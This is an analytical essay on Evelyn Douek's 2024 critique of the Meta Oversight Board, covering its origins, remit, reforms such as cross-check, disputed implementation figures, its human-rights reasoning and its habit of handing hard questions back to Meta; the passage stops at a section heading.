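# Evelyn Douek's Verdict on the Meta Oversight Board

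## The Oversight Board and what Douek expected of it in 2019

The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts, set up and funded by Meta, who review some of the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Evelyn Douek (2024) credits the Board with real independence from Meta, with reforms that campaigners had sought for years, and with revealing some of Meta's hidden procedures. Her verdict is still critical. She argues that the members have avoided their hardest questions, explained little of their reasoning in rulings and measured their own effect badly, and that people have come to respect the Board anyway.

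Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, wrote about the Board before it had any members. Knowing what she expected of it in 2019 makes her 2024 criticisms easier to follow.

### How the Board came about

Content moderation means making and enforcing rules about what users may post on a platform. By early 2018 it had become a serious liability for Meta, then called Facebook. Russian operatives had used the company's platforms to influence the 2016 US presidential election. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of millions of users. United Nations investigators blamed Facebook for the spread of hatred against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

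In January 2018 Noah Feldman, a constitutional law professor at Harvard, wrote a short memo proposing a "Facebook Supreme Court". Kate Klonick's *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020) traces what happened next, drawing on interviews and access to the team that built the Board. Feldman gave the memo to Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer and a close friend, who passed it to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Staff were already working on a similar idea. Zuckerberg raised the idea in an interview that April, a little over a week before a congressional hearing, and committed to it in a blog post in November. Meta then consulted 650 people from 88 countries in workshops and meetings, published a Charter in September 2019 and named the first members in May 2020, some months late.

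Feldman and Zuckerberg wanted somewhat different things. Feldman thought that advocacy groups were pressing platforms to take down too much, and he wanted "an effective counterweight to censorship". Zuckerberg also mentioned free expression, but his case for the Board was mostly procedural. It would keep his staff from holding too much power and reassure users that the company was not making decisions for commercial reasons. Douek allows for a charitable reading, in which Zuckerberg gave up power so that people could see justice done, and a cynical one, in which he wanted someone else to take the blame. Klonick adds an economic explanation that fits either reading. Meta makes money by showing ads to people who stay on the site, and it created the Board to build the trust that keeps them there.

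### What happens to an appeal

If Meta removes a user's post as hate speech, the user must exhaust Meta's internal appeals before asking the Board to take the case. The steps after that are in the Board's founding document, the Charter. The Oversight Board (2023) published a revised version of it.

The Board's staff narrow the requests to a pool, and the members choose the very few cases most likely to guide later decisions. Company representatives expected the Board to take dozens of high-profile cases rather than thousands, according to Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019). A panel of members, including at least one from the region concerned, then hears the case. The user may submit a written statement, Meta supplies information, and the panel may consult experts.

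The panel asks whether Meta's decision was consistent with its content policies and values, and pays particular attention to human rights norms that protect free expression. Members try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by majority. They show their ruling to the whole Board, and a majority of the Board can send the case to a new panel. Once the ruling is final, the Board publishes it with reasons in plain language.

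If the user wins, Meta has promised to restore the post promptly, unless that would break the law. Only this ruling on the particular post, called the case decision, binds Meta. For identical posts in a similar context, Meta has promised only to examine whether it can feasibly treat them the same way. The panel may also make recommendations, such as rewriting the rule under which Meta removed the post. Meta must consider these and answer in public, but it may refuse them. It had 30 days to answer when Lawfare wrote *General Documents*, an undated guide to the Board. Meta can also ask for a general opinion on its policies outside any case, and it may ignore that advice too. Douek points out that the Charter contains no means of enforcement, so even the binding decisions depend on Meta keeping its word.

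### Money, members and remit

Meta pays for the Board through a trust, so that managers who dislike a ruling cannot stop the members' salaries. According to Klonick, the design team weighed yearly funding, which would have made the trustees ask Meta for money every year, against a permanent endowment, which might have left a fortune with a failed institution. The team settled on an irrevocable grant of $130 million, enough for about six years, and Meta added $150 million in 2022. Meta appoints the trustees, who formally appoint the Board's members and may remove them for breaching the code of conduct, but not for how they decide cases.

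In *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), Brent Harris announced on the company's behalf that it planned for 40 members. By the time of Douek's 2024 article, the Board had never had more than 23.

The Board's remit was much narrower than its name suggests. At first, users could appeal only removals, not decisions to leave a post up. The Board also had no general power to review Meta's decisions about accounts, advertising, events, groups, product features or amplification (how widely the platform spreads a post). Meta could still refer such questions to the Board, as it did with Donald Trump's suspended account in 2021. Douek sums up the design as fairly robust independence within an extremely limited jurisdiction.

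### Why a company would limit its own power

Douek wrote *Facebook's "Oversight Board"* (2019) before the final design was public, working mainly from a draft charter. She began by asking why Zuckerberg would give up any of his almost complete control of the company when public anger alone could not force him to.

Scholars of authoritarian states had asked a similar question about dictators who allow their courts some independence, and Douek borrowed their answers. She used "authoritarian" only to describe an executive without formal internal checks, which is ordinary in a company, and did not mean the comparison as an insult.

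The most important of her answers is legitimacy. Douek means sociological legitimacy, a term she takes from the legal scholar Richard Fallon for the belief among those affected that an authority deserves support, whether or not it does. People who hold that belief will put up with decisions they dislike, which makes them easier to govern. Legitimacy lets a dictator use less force, and it would help Meta keep users, reassure advertisers and reduce hostility from governments. Egypt strengthened its courts in the late 1950s and 1960s partly to stop investors from taking their money abroad, and Douek thought the Board could reassure Meta's commercial partners in a similar way. Meta had very little legitimacy to begin with. In a Pew survey that she cites, only 31% of American adults had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in social media companies to decide which offensive posts to remove.

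She gives three further reasons. First, a company that restrains itself may head off stricter laws. After Facebook, Google and Twitter began to disclose more about political advertisements, a bill to compel such disclosure made little progress in Congress. Second, a company can shift blame. Many hotels and restaurants in segregated parts of the United States lobbied for civil rights laws that would force them to serve Black customers, because they wanted the business but feared their neighbors' reaction if they desegregated voluntarily. The law let them say they had no choice, and a Board ruling could let Meta say the same. Third, appeals help leaders find out where subordinates are misapplying the rules, although Douek expected little of this from a body that would hear so few cases.

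Authoritarian rulers often leave judges independent but keep important subjects away from them. Douek saw the same danger in the draft charter. In her example, if the Board could review removals but not ranking, Meta could escape review by leaving a post up and showing it to almost nobody. She wanted the Board to hear disputes over advertising rules and over any use of ranking to enforce content rules. Meta gave it neither power, and in 2024 she repeated the comparison with authoritarian courts.

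### What the Board could and could not do

Douek thought many people were hoping for the wrong things from the Board. Some wanted it to give users a fair hearing. In the first three months of 2019, Meta acted against nearly 73 million pieces of content, excluding spam, and received nearly 25 million requests for appeal, or about 275,000 a day. A panel of part-time experts could correct only a tiny fraction of the errors in so many appeals.

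Douek thought it equally hopeless to expect the Board to act as a court that would settle the rules of speech for the world, as others imagined, because people disagree too deeply about what free speech is for. American lawyers tend to start from liberty, while German and South African lawyers start from human dignity, so they reach different answers on hate speech. The Board also could not represent everyone it would rule on, since forty members would not be enough for one from each of Africa's 54 countries.

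Douek thought the Board could do two smaller jobs well. One was to clear blockages in Meta's rule-making, an idea she takes from the constitutional scholar Rosalind Dixon. Some blockages are blind spots, which arise when staff write a rule in a hurry and do not foresee the cases it will cover. Others come from inertia, when nobody has time to revisit a rule or disagreement leaves the old one in place. For example, Meta left up the posts of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones until other platforms removed him and forced it to reconsider. A reviewer who looks at a rule later, in light of a real post, can notice such problems and make the company respond.

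The Board's other job was public reasoning, which means publishing reasons that people who disagree with a decision could still accept as a fair basis for it. Douek called this the Board's defining characteristic. Meta already had staff and outside consultants to tell it the right answer, but no one who explained that answer in public. She relied on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that power over people who disagree is legitimate only if its holders justify it in terms those people can respect. She also relied on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people judge authorities more by the fairness of their procedures than by whether they themselves win.

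Douek's best illustration comes from Twitter. The company suspended the journalist David Neiwert because his profile picture, the cover of his own book about the far right, showed Ku Klux Klan hoods. He refused to change it until Twitter staff explained that they allowed no such images in profile pictures, where they are especially prominent. Neiwert still thought the decision was wrong, but he changed the picture. This shows the kind of acceptance Douek had in mind, but it is thin evidence that published rulings would win over millions of strangers, because it is a single case and Twitter explained its decision privately to the person affected.

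### The case for weak-form review

The most original part of the 2019 article is its argument that the Board should not have the last word. Lawyers call review "strong-form" when legislators find it very hard to override the court's decision, as when the US Supreme Court strikes down a statute. In weak-form review, a version of which exists in Britain, the body under review may override the reviewer's decision. Thomas Kadri, a legal scholar, had objected that talk of accountability would be hollow if Facebook could overrule decisions it disliked.

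Douek replied that overrides would be rare, because Meta had advertised the Board so heavily that defying it would be embarrassing, and defying it often would destroy its benefit to the company. She thought that when Meta did override a ruling, it would probably have to explain why, which would be better than saying nothing.

She also thought weak-form review better suited to disputes over speech, which usually set one person's rights against another's. A new institution with little public trust should be humble about settling such disputes for good. People's understanding of online speech also keeps changing. After the mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Meta was revising its policies daily to stop copies of the killer's video. An earlier Board ruling that sharing a link could never count as hate speech would have hindered those changes.

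Douek's most practical argument was that Meta would be more willing to let the Board examine ranking and advertising if Meta kept the power to say no. Meta did keep that power over its policies, but it still excluded ranking and advertising. It treats the Board's rulings on individual posts as final, while its duty to respond to recommendations amounts, as Klonick noted, to weak-form review.

Douek conceded that courts protect unpopular minorities because majorities cannot easily overrule them, whereas little besides good faith would stop Meta from overruling the Board to please a majority. She hoped Meta's wish to pass blame to the Board would keep the company from doing so. That seems plausible when a ruling is merely unpopular, but less so when it would cost the company money.

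### Doubts about legitimacy

Still, Douek did not expect the Board to win legitimacy easily. It had no long history to draw on, and Meta could not make a fully believable promise to obey it. She cites the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet on the general problem that a ruler who can change the constitution at will can also abandon any check that becomes inconvenient, and everyone knows it. As long as obeying the Board serves Meta's interests, the Board hardly constrains it, and if those interests change, Meta can close the Board. This is slightly at odds with her confidence that Meta would rarely override the Board. Both can be true only while outsiders keep watching and Meta cares what they think.

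The members would also lack agreed principles to reason from. Meta proposed a set of values that included voice, safety, equity, dignity, equality and privacy. "A list that includes everything prioritizes nothing," Douek wrote, and hard cases are hard because these values conflict. Nor had users chosen the values. Judges can rely on shared professional habits of argument, but many of the Board's members would not be lawyers, and neither would most of their readers. Douek mentioned international human rights law, a body of treaty-based rules written mainly for states, as a possible foundation with some independent standing. She did not pursue it because Meta showed no sign of basing its rules on it, though the Board later took it up.

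Even so, Douek did not reject the project. She advised Meta and the future members to accept the Board's limits and to make giving reasons central to its design. She thought the Board should be compared with Meta's existing process, which was haphazard and opaque, and that by this standard it showed "real promise". In 2024 she agreed that the Board had improved on that process, but called the comparison "a low bar".

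## What the Board changed at Meta and how well it explained its rulings

The Board has done better at clearing blockages in Meta's rule-making than at explaining decisions in public, the two jobs Douek set out for it in 2019. Most of the evidence in her 2024 article ends on 30 June 2023, but some of her conclusions can be checked against later figures from the Board and Meta.

### Reforms that Meta had put off

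Palestinian activists had campaigned against censorship by social media companies since 2016. In September 2021, in a case about a shared Al Jazeera post, the Board recommended that Meta hire a body with no ties to either side to examine its moderation of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Meta commissioned the advisory group Business for Social Responsibility, which reported a year later that unintentional bias had harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, attributes much of the bias to a lack of language skills inside Meta and poor guidance for moderators. Weak language skills had also led Meta to leave up antisemitic posts. Meta promised more moderators who could read the relevant dialects and introduced a Hebrew classifier, software that flags posts likely to break a rule.

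Campaigners had also wanted Meta to disclose when governments ask it to take posts down. The Board took this up in a 2021 case about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Meta agreed to notify users when it removes their posts at a government's request outside any legal process, and to publish the number of such requests. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that notification rates rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and reached nearly 100% for posts restricted under local law. Those figures cover formal reports that a post is illegal, so they are little help in assessing how Meta handles informal requests.

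Both reforms addressed what Douek had called inertia in 2019, since Meta knew about the complaints but had not acted on them. The reforms are also her best evidence that the Board made a difference, because other outsiders had asked for the same changes without success.

Some of the other blockages were due to simple neglect. Meta had not translated its rules into Punjabi, one of the world's most widely spoken languages, until the Board told it to. In the Öcalan case, the Board discovered that Meta had lost an internal exception to one of its policies for three years and may have wrongly removed many posts as a result. Douek writes that the Board acts as "a glorified auditor" in such cases. She accepts that the corrections helped users, but doubts they should have taken years and $280 million.

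The Board's work on cross-check went further. Under this programme, Meta gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal to avoid mistakes. The programme grew to cover millions of accounts, and posts that broke the rules could stay up for weeks or months while awaiting review. Meta had not been open with the Board about any of this. After a whistleblower exposed the programme and newspapers reported that Meta had misled the Board, the company asked the Board to review the programme.

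The Board made 32 recommendations on cross-check in December 2022. Meta changed how it chooses and audits the accounts on the cross-check list. It also reported that, for 90% of the review tasks created in the first half of 2023, the time to a decision fell by 96% compared with the previous six months. Delays mattered because harmful posts spread fastest soon after they appear. Meta staff interviewed by Lawfare singled out cross-check among their hard-won reforms, some of which colleagues had at first resisted.

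The cross-check programme still has gaps. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on how Meta had handled the Brazilian elections and the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement. According to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), Meta had wrongly acted against that account and against advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Board asked why cross-check had not covered these accounts.

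Douek also credits the members with learning as they worked. Their early rulings depended on details such as competing translations of one post. Later they used individual errors to look for faults in the systems that produced them, which made their recommendations more likely to affect the millions of posts that no panel would review.

### What Meta refused or concealed

Meta conceded less on some of the most contentious subjects. The Board's ruling on Donald Trump's suspended account asked Meta to review its possible role in spreading the election-fraud story behind the violence of January 6, 2021, and to publish its findings. Meta did not do so in any meaningful way. It also withdrew a request for policy advice about the war in Ukraine, against the Board's wishes.

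Meta also did not publish the report the Board wanted on how the company had enforced its rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Board may share the blame. Board staff members Shiffman, Miller and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper *Burden of Proof* that Meta first took this as a request about COVID-19 misinformation, when the Board meant enforcement of all the rules. The Board had bundled several requests into one recommendation and not defined what would count as success. It now asks for one change at a time and states how it will judge the result.

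The Board also depends on Meta for information. Meta fully answered 86% of the Board's questions in 2022, but it may decline if it decides the Board does not reasonably need the information, and the Board cannot compel an answer. Meta has also given wrong answers, misleading the Board about cross-check and misstating how often it had used its newsworthiness exception, which keeps up posts that break a rule but serve the public interest. Douek therefore describes the Board's achievement as accountability in a thin sense, meaning that Meta has to explain its decisions but suffers no penalty beyond a public rebuke. She still thinks this is valuable, partly because members of Congress have used the Board's findings to pressure Meta.

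### Appeals and overturned decisions

In its annual reports, the Board uses large numbers to show that users want it and that it is tough on Meta. In 2022 it received an appeal every 24 seconds on average, or 3,537 a day. Douek compares this with Meta's own figures for the last quarter of that year, when the company took action on 35,608,178 pieces of content a day:

3,537 ÷ 35,608,178 ≈ 0.0001, or about 0.01%

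That is roughly one appeal to the Board for every 10,000 items. (Douek's article misprints the result as 0.0001%.) The true share is lower, because users can also appeal Meta's decisions to leave up reported posts, and Meta's figure omits those decisions.

Users must appeal to Meta first, so a fairer comparison is between the Board's 3,537 daily appeals and the 140,598 internal appeals that Meta received each day. The Board's figure is 2.5% of Meta's, or about one in forty. Even this is a poor measure of demand, because some users may never have heard of the Board or may see little point in appealing to a body that hears so few cases. Others may have no real grounds for complaint.

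The Board has also decided very few cases. It issued 45 decisions in its first three years, while the nine justices of the US Supreme Court issued full opinions in 60 cases in their 2021 term alone. The comparison is a little harsh because the Board's members work part-time, but Douek notes that they have ample funds and routinely miss their own deadlines.

The Board reported that it had overturned 70% of the decisions it reviewed in its first year. That figure overstates its conflict with Meta, because in many of these cases the two no longer disagreed by the time the Board ruled. In one early case, Meta's software had removed a Brazilian user's Instagram post about the signs of breast cancer. Meta admitted the mistake, restored the post and asked the Board to drop the case. The Board refused, reasoning that Meta could otherwise avoid review whenever it liked by conceding. Refusing was sensible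 and allowed the Board to recommend changes to the software, but it still recorded the result as overturning Meta.

Meta often makes such concessions. In 2022 it admitted that it had been wrong in 32 of the 50 cases the Board shortlisted. A high overturn rate is therefore better evidence of careless enforcement than of the Board forcing Meta to change its mind.

### How many recommendations Meta has carried out

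By the end of 2023, Meta had refused only 50 of the Board's 251 recommendations. But this count gives equal weight to a request to define "non-medical drugs" and a request to investigate bias in a war, and it doesn't show whether the other 201 recommendations helped anyone. Meta has also been generous in describing its own compliance. When the Board asked it to spend more on digital literacy, Meta said it was implementing the recommendation in full by continuing its existing programmes.

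Board staff apply a stricter standard and look for proof. Shiffman and colleagues give the position on 11 December 2023:

| Status | Share of all recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published evidence of full implementation | 17% |
| Published evidence of partial implementation | 10% |
| Meta reports progress | 33% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without proof | 19% |
| Meta declined, ignored or reframed it | 20% |
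| Awaiting a first response | 1% |

The Board could confirm that Meta had at least partly implemented 27% of its recommendations. The total rises to 79% when it includes work that Meta described but had not proved.

This helps to explain why the Oversight Board says in its five-year report that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. A few months earlier, the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gave almost the same figure, 74%, for "implementation or progress". The Board seems to have dropped the words "or progress" in the five-year report.

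Meta's own records make the 75% figure hard to believe as a measure of finished work. According to Turner, Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. In an appendix, Meta lists 49 as in progress and 17 as long term. Adding the 50 earlier refusals gives 116 that Meta had refused or not finished, so at most 64% were complete, unless Meta later reversed some refusals.

### Whether the changes helped anyone

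Douek's deeper objection is that even an accurate count would measure the Board's effect on Meta rather than its effect on users and the wider public, which is what matters. She accuses the Board of showing little interest in the difference. It recommends clearer rules, fuller explanations and more appeals, and assumes that these help without testing whether they do.

Shiffman and colleagues give a different explanation. Board staff have asked Meta for data that would reveal effects, such as how often moderators make mistakes and how often users break the rules again. Meta has often hesitated, citing privacy and security, and sometimes it does not collect the data. After the breast cancer case, Meta disclosed that better software had sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers over 30 days instead of removing them automatically. A second tool sent another 1,000. Meta would not give the total number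 of breast cancer posts it had removed, so outsiders could not tell how much of the problem it had fixed.

In another case, Meta mistook an Indigenous artist's post about unmarked graves at a residential school in Canada for hate speech and removed it. The Board asked Meta to test how accurately its moderators handled posts that condemn abuse or raise awareness of it. Thirteen months later, Meta sent an overall accuracy figure for its hate speech enforcement, which it called "consistently very high". A system can have high overall accuracy and still fail a small group badly, such as the one the Board was worried about.

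This answers part of Douek's charge, because it shows that the staff did look for effects on users. It does not explain why the Board advertises success without that evidence. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* mostly reports how many people used a new feature:

- In February 2024 Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules, and 80% of those appealing used a new option to explain the context of their post. The Board does not say how many got their posts back. Meta had said in 2023 that only 2% of the information users supplied with appeals was useful.
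- Nearly 3 million users who had broken a rule for the first time began a short lesson in place of a penalty, and more than 80% finished it. The Board does not report whether they broke the rules again.
- In 29 days, Facebook users saw 360 million items that Meta had labelled as made or altered with AI. They clicked on the labels of 6 million, or fewer than 2%. Neither number reveals whether the labels helped anyone recognise a fake.

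Two figures come closer to measuring effects. The Board had told Meta to allow an Iranian protest slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei" but can also mean "down with Khamenei". Meta gave no proof that it had complied, so Board staff counted public posts containing the slogan before and after. They found nearly 30% more on Instagram but no significant change on Facebook. The five-year report mentions only the Instagram result. The other figure concerns "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other word. After Meta relaxed its rule on the word, the daily number of widely viewed posts containing it rose by 19.5%.

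These figures suggest that more speech stayed online. Whether that is a benefit depends on the Board's purpose, which Douek complains it has never stated. If the purpose is to resist censorship, as Noah Feldman wanted, the Board's record looks good, because when it changed the outcome of a case, it restored the post in all but three instances. The libertarian Cato Institute's *New Report Analyzing Meta's Oversight Board Finds Mixed Impact Advancing Free Expression* disputes even this. By its count, the Board let left-leaning speech stay up in 90% of cases and right-leaning speech in 41%. The gap may partly reflect which posts reached the Board and how the study's author labelled them. Still, the study judges the Board against a stated goal, which the Board's own reports rarely do.

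### A human rights test written for governments

Douek is most critical of the Board's public reasoning. The Charter told members to pay attention to human rights norms on free expression, and they went further by making international human rights law the basis of every ruling. They use a three-part test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that limits when governments may restrict speech:

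1. **Legality.** The rule must be public, and clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The rule must serve a recognised purpose, such as protecting other people's rights or public order.
3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must be needed for that purpose and go no further than it has to.

The test gives the Board a standard that Meta did not write. In 2021 Meta removed a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". The Board agreed that the comment broke Meta's bullying rule, but it overturned the removal because the rule itself failed the test. Douek sees this as a sign of real independence.

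But Meta is not a government. It cannot imprison or fine anyone, though people who lose an account can lose income or friends. People can leave Facebook more easily than they can leave a country. Courts worry that governments will silence their opponents, while the usual worry about a company is that it will put profit first. Meta also has milder tools than most governments, such as showing a post to fewer people, and it has speech or business interests of its own. Some restrictions that would be wrong for a state may therefore be acceptable for Meta, but someone has to work out which ones and why.

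In one of its first rulings, the Board called this its "principal task", but Douek finds that the Board never seriously attempted it. In April 2021, for example, the Board allowed Meta to ban blackface, including portrayals of Zwarte Piet, a character in Dutch tradition. It acknowledged that human rights law would not let a state impose a general ban. The majority pointed to evidence that such images harm Black people, but did not explain why that harm could justify a ban by a company but not by a government. In later rulings, the Board often defended the test only by noting that it had always used it.

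Helfer and Land (2023) are more hopeful in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*. They compare the Board with international human rights tribunals and conclude that it could become a meaningful check on Meta, partly by working out the company's duties case by case. Douek agrees that the Board is well placed to work out these duties, which is why its failure to do so bothers her. In its five-year report, the Board says it has built a practical model for applying human rights duties to companies. It concedes that this takes "a degree of interpretation and imagination", but does not explain how Meta's duties differ from a state's.

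### Three rulings on warning screens

Douek's clearest example of the problem is a set of three rulings about warning screens, which cover an image until the user clicks to see it.

In June 2022 the Board considered a graphic video of a wounded person in Sudan. It approved Meta's decision to restore the video behind a screen. The Board said the screen protected the dignity of the victim and the family and placed no "undue burden" on people who wanted to watch.

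Five months later, the Board ruled on a post that compared the Russian army in Ukraine to the Nazis and included a photograph of what looked like a dead body face down in a street. This time it told Meta to remove the warning screen. The Board reasoned that the photograph showed no "clear visual indicators of violence", so the screen was an unnecessary limit on free expression. It listed the Sudan ruling among its sources but did not discuss it. A minority of members thought Meta should be free to err on the side of caution.

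In June 2023 the Board again approved a warning screen, this time for a video that showed Armenian prisoners of war and casualties. It followed its Sudan ruling and acknowledged the tension with the Russian case, but said little more than that the Russian photograph had been less graphic.

The three results can be reconciled. A screen burdens speech only slightly, but it still needs a reason. Visible wounds are one reason, and protecting the dignity of victims whom viewers might recognise is another. The Russian photograph showed no obvious wounds, and the body lay face down, which made it harder to identify. Douek says that the first two rulings need not conflict.

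The Board's reasoning is harder to defend. In the Sudan case it stressed how little a warning screen burdens the viewer, and in the Russian case it treated the same burden as decisive without explaining what had changed. Human rights law alone cannot supply the answer, since the authorities on it had never considered warning screens on social media. A moderator would have to guess how graphic a new photograph must be to justify a screen. Members do not sign their rulings, and they recorded a minority view in only 14 of 39 cases, usually in a sentence or two. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the Board changed its mind about warning screens or whether different members happened to hear each case.

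## Why the Board avoided hard questions and still gained respect

In several of the most contentious cases, the Board criticized how Meta had handled the matter but returned the question to Meta instead of settling it. The Board's thin reasoning would matter less if its rulings had settled those questions.

### Three questions the Board handed back

Meta suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and asked the Board to review the decision. In May the Board agreed that Meta had been right to restrict him, but it objected to the open-ended suspension and gave the company six months to decide again. Douek calls this "an abdication of duty", because Meta had created the Board to make this kind of decision. Sending the decision back was also convenient for the Board, since a ruling either way would have caused outrage and Meta might have defied it. Douek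 goes a little far in treating the ruling as no decision, since the Board did approve the original restriction. But it left open whether Trump could come back, which was what most people wanted to know.

In July 2022 Meta asked whether it should still be removing false claims about COVID-19 now that the pandemic had changed. In April 2023 the Board advised Meta to keep the policy for now, consult more widely and reassess each of the 80 claims it was removing, though Meta had more or less asked the Board to do that reassessment. The Board also failed to mention one of its first rulings, which had told Meta to restore a post about a supposed COVID-19 cure because its potential harm was not "imminent" enough. Anyone trying to work out when a medical falsehood is dangerous enough to remove would have wanted to know how that ruling fit with the later advice.

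The third case concerned nudity. Meta has banned most nudity, including women's nipples, since its early days. The ban keeps pornography off the platforms, as many users want, but it also stigmatises breastfeeding and falls hardest on women, LGBTQ people and societies where people traditionally go bare-chested. Human rights law would not let a state impose such a ban, so asking whether a company may do so for business reasons is a good way to test how Meta's duties differ from a government's.

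The Board faced this question in early 2023 and found comments from trans and non-binary people persuasive. It told Meta to study the policy's effect on human rights and then "define clear, objective, rights-respecting criteria". Douek objects that defining those criteria was a core part of the Board's own job.

### Why criticism is safer than an answer

Douek calls this habit strategic avoidance, which means putting off a contentious decision to protect the standing of the institution that should make it. The idea comes from research on courts. A new court unsure of its power may avoid divisive cases until it has enough support to withstand a backlash. She thinks the Board's position gives its members a similar motive.

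Meta obeys the Board mainly because defying a body the public respects would be embarrassing, so the members need public approval to have any power. To win it, they have to look tough, since few people would respect an overseer that always sided with the company paying for it. But if they demand too much, Meta may decide that refusing would hurt it less than complying. A refusal makes the Board look weak and lowers public approval, which makes the Board easier for Meta to ignore the next time.

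Criticising Meta's procedures lets the members avoid this difficulty. They appear tough, and Meta can promise a better process without giving up much. People on both sides of the dispute can still hope to win. A clear answer on Trump or nudity would have disappointed one side and perhaps Meta as well.

Suzanne Nossel, a Board member who then ran the writers' organisation PEN America, described this worry when she said of the Board's early period that "if we play too hardball, they may shut us out entirely". The need for approval would also explain why the Board puts so much effort into publicity. Douek remarks that it sometimes acts "more like an influencer than a governing body". Its members have appeared at the UN General Assembly, the Aspen Ideas Festival and South by Southwest, and its Twitter account has reposted compliments.

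### Why the approach won respect

Early critics called the Board a "folly" and "toothless". Within a few years, major newspapers were covering its decisions much as they cover court rulings. The American Civil Liberties Union and a UN special rapporteur sent it comments on cases, and Israel's Supreme Court mentioned it in a judgment. The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis+ included its decisions, and the *Harvard Law Review* published a commentary on one of them.

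Douek argues that the Board gained respect because most of its audiences thought Mark Zuckerberg should not have the final say over so much of the world's speech, though they disagreed about what should replace him and even about whether Meta removes too much or too little. People on either side of that argument welcome published reasons, consultations and appeals. Lawmakers do too, and the European Union, Texas and Florida have all passed laws that require platforms to give users reasons and a chance to appeal. A public rebuke of Meta also satisfies people who are angry with it, even when the rebuke does the company little harm.

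Douek concludes that respect for an overseer is poor evidence of its worth, because the Board became respected while neglecting important parts of its job. A good reputation can even do harm if it persuades people that the problem is being handled. She does not claim that this has happened with lawmakers, who kept drafting rules for Meta.

The argument is persuasive, but Douek's evidence of respect comes mostly from journalists, academics, lawyers and campaigners. It is harder to tell whether ordinary users respect the Board. It received 9,666 public comments on Trump's suspension, but only 245 on all its cases in the second half of 2023. People may also submit comments because they have nowhere else to go, even if they do not much respect the Board.

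It is also unclear how much Meta gained from the Board's reputation. Douek notes that Meta seemed to receive as much criticism for letting Trump return as Twitter and YouTube did, although those companies had decided abruptly and explained little. Shifting blame was supposed to be one of the benefits to Meta of funding the Board.

### Other explanations for the avoidance

Members might avoid hard questions for reasons unrelated to the Board's reputation. One possible reason is that they work part-time, but that does not explain the COVID-19 opinion very well, because they spent about nine months on it and still left the main task to Meta.

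A more serious alternative to her theory is that members seek consensus. When they disagree about nudity or a former president, nearly all of them can still sign a ruling that tells Meta to study the matter and decide again, and they might do so without considering public opinion. Members protecting the Board would avoid cases that could provoke Meta or the public, while members seeking consensus would avoid any case that divides them, however obscure. Outsiders cannot easily tell from unsigned rulings which motive members have.

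Some questions were also very hard. Deciding which of 80 medical claims are still dangerous takes knowledge of public health, and most Board members are lawyers, journalists, former politicians and human rights advocates. It made sense to send Meta to specialists. But the Board could still have said how likely and how serious a harm must be before Meta removes a false claim, and left the specialists to apply that standard.

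Three cases are not many, either, and the Board answered some difficult questions in the same period. In June 2023 it called on Meta to suspend the accounts of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, over a threatening speech. It had already told Meta to allow the Iranian slogan against Khamenei. The Board was bolder about foreign leaders than about disputes that divided Americans, and Meta had more to fear from American politicians. That fits Douek's theory, though with so few cases the pattern could be chance. She admits it is "impossible to know" whether a bolder Board could have gained as much influence.

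### Does the criticism fit her earlier views?

In 2019 Douek wanted the Board to be humble and to leave Meta the last word. Her later criticism of the Board for leaving decisions to Meta is mostly consistent with that position. Weak-form review still requires the reviewer to give an answer, because without one Meta has nothing to override or explain.

The COVID-19 and nudity cases were good opportunities for this kind of review. The Board's advice on both policies was non-binding, so Meta could have rejected a clear answer and given its reasons. A ruling on Trump's account, by contrast, would have bound the company, so Douek's earlier argument for humility gives the members a better excuse in that case. That argument is also in tension with her 2024 complaint that the Board fails to provide "some measure of finality".

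### The comparison with human rights tribunals

Helfer and Land's article contains a possible reply to Douek's, though it was published first. They compare the Board with bodies such as the European Court of Human Rights, which also depends on the continued support of those it judges and receives far more complaints than it can easily handle. They think the Board can use its narrow binding powers, which critics see as a weakness, to expand its authority gradually, as human rights tribunals have done. Presumably Meta finds it easier to accept an overseer whose binding orders cover only single posts, and the Board can ask for more in its non-binding advice. Helfer and Land saw signs of this in the Board's detailed recommendations and in its questions about Meta's algorithms and contacts with governments.

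If Helfer and Land are right, the Board's early caution could help it later, and 2024 was too soon to judge the results. But Meta alone decides whether to keep funding the Board, whereas dozens of states support the European Court and no single government can close it. Helfer and Land recognise this, and also warn that Meta may resist a more ambitious Board or use it to avoid stricter regulation.

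A tribunal also needs cases to develop its principles, and Douek uses their own figures to argue that the Board heard too few. The European Court was the only human rights tribunal with a budget close to the Board's, and it reviewed about 36,000 cases in 2021, while the Board reviewed 20.

Helfer and Land thought the Board could gradually gain authority, while Douek saw few signs that Meta would widen the Board's remit. She predicted that if the members kept avoiding hard questions, the Board would "consign itself to irrelevance" and Meta would stop sending it the most difficult decisions.

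### Meta changes course without the Board

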